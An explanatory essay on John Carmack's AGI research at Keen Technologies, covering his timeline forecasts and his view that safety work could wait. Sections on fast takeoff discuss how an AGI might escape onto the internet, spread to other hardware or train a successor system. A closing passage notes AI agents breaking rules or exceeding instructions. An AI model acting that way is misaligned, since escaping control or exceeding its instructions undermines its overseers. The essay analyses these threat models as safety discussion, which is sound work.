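At a 2025 conference in Edmonton, Carmack showed a robot Keen had been building that plays Atari games with a camera and a real joystick. Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025) summarises his argument that AI researchers had become too comfortable with "turn-based" simulations. In the usual tests, the game pauses while the program chooses its next move, but the real world doesn't pause.

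The talk is hard to reconcile with what Carmack told Fridman three years earlier. He called working with physical objects in real time "an enormous handicap" and said he would almost count out anyone who made it a cornerstone of their approach to AGI. His years working on rockets had taught him that mechanical parts always fail and that the fifth copy of something may not behave like the other four.

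Keen's engineers ran into both problems. *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026), which Carmack and Sutton co-authored, describes how screws came loose, plastic gears wore out and the robot's jerky movements wrecked the joystick. The engineers fixed these faults, and the finished system costs under $1,000 and can run for weeks. It takes about 165 milliseconds to respond to a picture on the screen, roughly as long as a person takes, not counting the time the program needs to choose a move.

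The program learned six games, including *Pong* and *Ms. Pac-Man*, in sessions of five and a half hours each. The researchers repeated every game at least four times, for a total of about 145 hours, and never had to step in. They then moved the trained programs to a second robot of identical design, and all six did worse. In *Pong*, the paddle moved the right way but kept narrowly missing the ball. In two of the games, the researchers let the program keep learning on the new robot, and its play improved.

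This result supports Carmack's long-standing interest in systems that never stop learning, since even a tiny change in the machinery can spoil a program's skill once it stops learning. It also partly explains why he changed his mind. In 2022 he already wanted any AGI he built to work in real time, at about 30 frames a second, the speed of the Atari program. He had expected to get that from simulated worlds, but the robot exposed delays and small physical differences that simulations usually leave out.

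The robot is a modest step towards AGI. Researchers had taught programs to play simulated Atari games more than a decade earlier, and Javed and colleagues wanted to test whether existing methods would work on a physical machine. Carmack had objected that DeepMind's Gato did not learn from scratch and was given a ready-made reward for each game. Javed and colleagues' program did learn from scratch, but it still gets a ready-made reward, through coded markers beside the picture.

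Sutton left a month after the paper. On 13 July 2026, he announced that he and Khurram Javed, the paper's lead author, had "broken away" to found a company, Oak Lab, according to Constantin (2026) in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*. Nichols (2026), in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, describes Oak Lab's goal as an AI agent that can run on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses.

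Sutton praised Carmack and said he wanted to follow only "a slightly different path". The two may have disagreed about how much of current AI is worth keeping. Sutton said that deep learning needed "fundamentally new ideas and a thorough reworking", whereas Carmack had said in 2023 that its existing tools would almost certainly lead to AGI once someone found the missing pieces. A search in December 2026 found no later news of Keen.

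## What did he then believe about when AGI would come and how dangerous it was?

In August 2019, three months before the announcement, Carmack told the podcaster Joe Rogan that there could be clear signs of AGI "maybe as soon as a decade from now". He acknowledged that most scientists working on it expected it to take at least a few decades, and that a few holdouts thought it couldn't happen at all. In the full passage, quoted in UploadVR's *The 5 Most Interesting Things John Carmack Told Joe Rogan*, he also says "potentially", and "as soon as" gives the earliest date he took seriously, which may not be the one he thought most likely.

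He based this on being a "strict materialist", someone who thinks the mind is just the body at work, and he saw no reason why a computer couldn't simulate that. This is a reason to think AGI is possible, which became the first premise of the November post, but not a reason to expect it by any particular date. Carmack's date probably came from the recent progress of machine learning, which he later gave as his reason for taking up the subject.

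He was right about the majority view. Machine-learning researchers surveyed by Katja Grace and colleagues in 2016 gave, in aggregate, a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at every task within 45 years, or by about 2061. But "clear signs" of AGI could appear long before a machine beat people at everything, so Carmack and the researchers were closer than the two dates suggest.

The November post doesn't mention when AGI might come or how dangerous it might be. Little can be read into these omissions, because Carmack had publicly given a date that August and was soon making a firmer forecast. He may have considered the dangers and dismissed them, or he may hardly have thought about them. The post does suggest that he felt no need to answer worries about safety before starting work. His tweet the next day about *Doom* and summoning demons was a joke. UploadVR's excerpts from Rogan's interview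 don't mention danger either, but they are only a few highlights from more than two hours of conversation.

Carmack gave a full account of his views on safety in August 2022. He had worked on AI for nearly three years by then, so it is unclear how many of those views he already held in 2019.

### Even odds by 2030

Carmack's main forecast is about "signs of life", his phrase for the first system that most people would recognise as an intelligent being, before it has much economic effect. He has dated the original forecast only from memory, saying in August 2022 that he had made it a couple of years earlier and in early 2023 that it was three or four years earlier. That places it in 2019 or 2020, and he could have made it before or after he announced his move.

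| When | What he expected | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| August 2019, quoted by UploadVR | Clear signs of AGI, perhaps within ten years | Not given |
| 2019 or 2020, as he later recalled | Signs of life in 2030 | 50% |
| August 2022, Lex Fridman Podcast | Signs of life in 2030 | 55–60% |
| Early 2023, Dallas Innovates | Signs of life in 2030 | 60% |
| Early 2023, Dallas Innovates | Signs of life by 2050 | 95% |

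These are rough numbers. Earlier in the same 2022 conversation on the Lex Fridman Podcast, while discussing self-driving cars, Carmack still gave a 50% chance of AGI in eight years. He added that people could put it through driver's ed if they had to.

The rise from 50% to 60% was a bigger change than it looks, because the deadline was closer. Suppose that in 2020 Carmack had thought signs of life equally likely to appear in each of the following years, given that they hadn't appeared yet. A 50% chance over ten years is then about 7% a year. After three years without signs of life, the chance of seeing them by 2030 would have fallen to 38%. To reach 60% with seven years left, he would have had to raise the yearly chance to about 12%. On this simple model he had become a good deal more optimistic, though he told Fridman that he sensed "a little" acceleration.

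If there were no signs of life by 2030, Carmack would probably regard that as a delay and not as evidence against the whole idea. He gave a 40% chance that there would be none by 2030, but only a 5% chance that there would be none by 2050. So if 2030 passed without them, his estimates would still imply a 35/40 chance, or nearly 88%, of seeing them in the next twenty years.

He chose 2030 partly because of how quickly he expected hardware to improve. He told Kushner in 2021 that nobody knew to within a factor of about a thousand how much computing power AGI would need, but that computers specialised for this work would become about a thousand times more powerful by 2030, perhaps sooner, which would make up for even a very bad guess. By 2022 he was allowing "the next couple decades" for the cost of AGI calculations to fall a thousandfold. Cost and raw performance are different measures, but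 he seems to have become more cautious about hardware while becoming more confident about the date.

He also told Fridman that experts' estimates of how far away AGI was had been falling. Ten years earlier, he said, a decent number of experts would have called AGI impossible or centuries away, and the median guess would have been 50 to 70 years. He thought his own estimate of eight years was on the optimistic side but no longer fringe. His description of the trend is fair, but the trend is weak evidence for his estimate because the experts were reacting to the same results that had persuaded him.

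### What would count

Carmack likes to give the example of a toddler with a learning disability, who can still enjoy a favourite TV show or video game and learn in a recognisably human way. In 2023 he told Dallas Innovates that such a creature would not be Einstein and couldn't even multiply.

He thought that if anyone could build this, the rest would be "a done deal". An army of engineers, cognitive scientists and child development specialists could then teach the system. They could save a copy before each lesson and go back to it if the lesson went badly. They could also teach two copies in different ways and keep the method that worked better. By repeating this, they could find the best route through a whole education.

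Carmack thought the AI of 2022 did not come close to passing this test, despite its impressive results. It produced an output for each input but did not keep learning from experience.

A bet on his forecast would be hard to settle. His 2023 definition requires most people to recognise the system as conscious, but he had told Fridman that consciousness is roughly how a brain feels when it is operating and that he didn't think subjective experience was important for intelligence. He also said he didn't care whether doubters were convinced, because the system would soon be doing people's jobs. But signs of life, as he defined them, might come before any large effect on the economy, so Carmack could easily think he had won for several years while many other people disagreed.

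Forecasts made in late 2026 are often about superintelligence rather than the kind of AI Carmack had forecast. Superintelligence usually means AI whose intellect exceeds anything humans are capable of, which is a far higher standard than a toddler's intellect. Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, reports that Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Carmack's old employer Meta, said in November 2026 that superintelligence was arriving soon. Wang wrote this after Levent Alpoge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, had published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which many mathematicians had considered the hardest open problem in their field. Alpoge produced the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. Carmack's forecast, however, depends on whether most people would call Claude a conscious being, and its mathematical ability doesn't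 settle that.

### Why he thought safety could wait

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Carmack said he stayed away from discussions of AI ethics and avoided "even really thinking about it". He also considered the debate about safety premature, and remarked that a certain class of people enjoy thinking about impractical things. He thought the debate should start once somebody had built an AI with the abilities of a toddler, "but probably not before then", and he wouldn't put any of his own money into safety work until then.

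He did acknowledge a principled case for starting early, which is that people are slow to reach a consensus or even come up with ideas, so they need a head start if AI is going to move very fast. "Maybe that's true," he said, but he disagreed because he did not believe in a fast takeoff, in which AI would go from roughly human-level to far beyond human control very quickly, for example in days or weeks.

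Carmack's case against a fast takeoff was mostly about hardware. An AGI that already took thousands of GPUs to run would need many more to grow quickly, and in 2022 it was difficult to rent even a thousand at once. Building a data centre to house them takes years. Carmack had heard people complain about one whose network was wired wrongly and took a month to rewire.

Carmack called the scenarios in which an AGI escapes onto the internet and instantly takes over "clearly nonsense", because even a computer that is perfect at hacking can open new network connections only at a limited rate. He also thought the computers it broke into might not be much use to it, because he expected engineers to design an AGI around one particular chip and one way of linking the chips together, so it couldn't simply move somewhere else.

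Fridman asked whether an AGI could spread across billions of smartphones. Carmack replied that in building a fast computer, adding processors had always been easier than moving data between them. A million phones on mobile connections might be able to run an AGI, but perhaps at a thousandth of the speed of a thousand GPUs in one warehouse, so an hour of thought on the GPUs would take the phones about six weeks.

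Carmack also expected cost to slow the spread of AGI. He guessed that a human-level AGI might cost $1,000 an hour to run at first, so only businesses would use it, and only for important decisions. He expected this to fall to about a dollar an hour over a couple of decades, and he would then like an "entourage" of AIs to follow him around and help.

He also thought intelligence came in smooth gradations. He believed animals are closer to people than most of us like to think, and that language and culture make the gap look wider. He therefore expected researchers to build something like an animal before something like a person, which would give everyone some warning.

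Carmack did mention some smaller dangers. He said the code for an AGI would fit on a thumb drive, so anyone could steal it, although the thief would still need the right data centre and the right series of experiences to educate it. He found it disturbing when people were cruel to robots or to Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, but thought there might be more danger in people becoming too emotionally attached to such limited machines.

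Elon Musk was much more worried than Carmack. Carmack believed Musk was completely serious about AGI as a threat to human existence, and had tried to get him to talk about it, but Musk didn't want to. Carmack sensed some fatalism in him.

### Where the argument is weak

Carmack's point about network connections rules out an instant takeover, which is the easiest version to dismiss, but he never said how long he expected the rise to take. A two-year takeoff would fit most of what he said about data centres, and two years is not long for the slow public debate he had just described.

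One critic discussing the interview online pointed out that an AGI wouldn't have to copy itself onto unfamiliar hardware. It could write or train a different system that suited whatever machines it could reach. The critic accepted that if progress was smooth, the first AGI probably wouldn't be good enough to do this, but thought it might wait until it was.

The same critic doubted that progress would be smooth if, as Carmack believed, only a handful of insights were missing. If several of those insights have to work together, a system missing one might be nearly useless, and adding it might produce a sudden jump in ability. Carmack could reply that even with every insight, a toddler-like AI would still need a long education. That is a good answer for the first such AI, but its owners could copy it once it was educated.

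Another difficulty with Carmack's argument is that it limits only how quickly hardware can grow, while much of his hope for AGI rested on better software. He hoped to find a clever hack, and he told Kushner that the choice of approach might make a 100-fold or 1,000-fold difference. An AGI as capable as a good researcher might find such a hack too, and could then run a hundred copies of itself in the data centre it already had.

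The GPU shortage Carmack described in 2022 might be over by the time an AGI tried to get more GPUs. In 2023 he told Dallas Innovates that sufficient hardware would be "reasonably commonly available" within a decade, about when he expected AGI.

It was also unclear how long safety work would take. Carmack wanted to begin the debate when toddler-level AGI appeared, but that was also when he wanted to have an army of engineers improve it as fast as possible. The critic thought he was overconfident about solving the safety problems once he could see what AGI looked like. Engineers had so far made only narrow systems safe, so they had never needed to make a general intelligence pursue exactly what people intended.

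Carmack touched on this problem but did not treat it as a safety problem. When Fridman asked whether an AI would need something like the fear of death, Carmack doubted it, because "we will be in control of the reward signals". He said something would have to make the system curious and lead it to set goals, but he had no strong opinion about what this master reward should be. A badly chosen one could give a capable system goals that nobody wanted, which is one of safety researchers' main worries.

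His best argument for waiting is that preparing for the wrong kind of machine can waste effort. Another participant in the online discussion partly agreed, saying that if Carmack managed to raise a childlike, brainlike AGI in virtual reality, safety researchers should throw out most of their existing work and concentrate on making that system safe. This is a reason to expect some early work to be useless, but not all of it, because general habits such as testing a system before trusting it would be useful for almost any design.

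By late 2026, AI agents that broke rules or went beyond their instructions were already a practical problem, even though most people did not regard any machine as a being. The kind of takeoff Carmack dismissed, in which an AI seizes the world's computers almost at once, had still not happened.

### Jobs and artificial colleagues

When Dallas Innovates asked in 2023 what was wrong with humans doing human tasks, Carmack compared AGI to population growth and immigration. He said the world was hugely better with 8 billion people than with 50 million living in caves, and he was confident that "welcoming artificial beings into our community" would speed up progress in the same way. He imagined a customer ordering "five Franks today and 10 Amys" from a cloud service and putting them to work, and called this the most mundane use of AGI he could think of.

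The comparison leaves out that immigrants earn wages and spend them, whereas the pay for a rented Frank would go to whoever owned the data centre. Greg Brockman's worry about a very small number of people owning the economy applies here.

In April 2025 remarks about AI tools for making games, which Willison copied onto his blog, Carmack was less certain about jobs. He expected the tools to make the world "vastly wealthier" in content, but he considered it an open question whether there would be more or fewer jobs for game developers. Game development could become like farming, where machines let a tiny part of the old workforce feed everyone, or like social media, where many people found new ways to make things at every scale. Either way, he thought refusing to use power tools because they take people's jobs was "not a winning strategy".

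He was still committed to AGI that year, and according to Amii's summary of his 2025 talk, he considered developing it the most important problem of the future. In his comments about jobs, he showed some concern about who might lose from AI, but he did not revise what he had told Fridman about takeoff or when to start work on safety.
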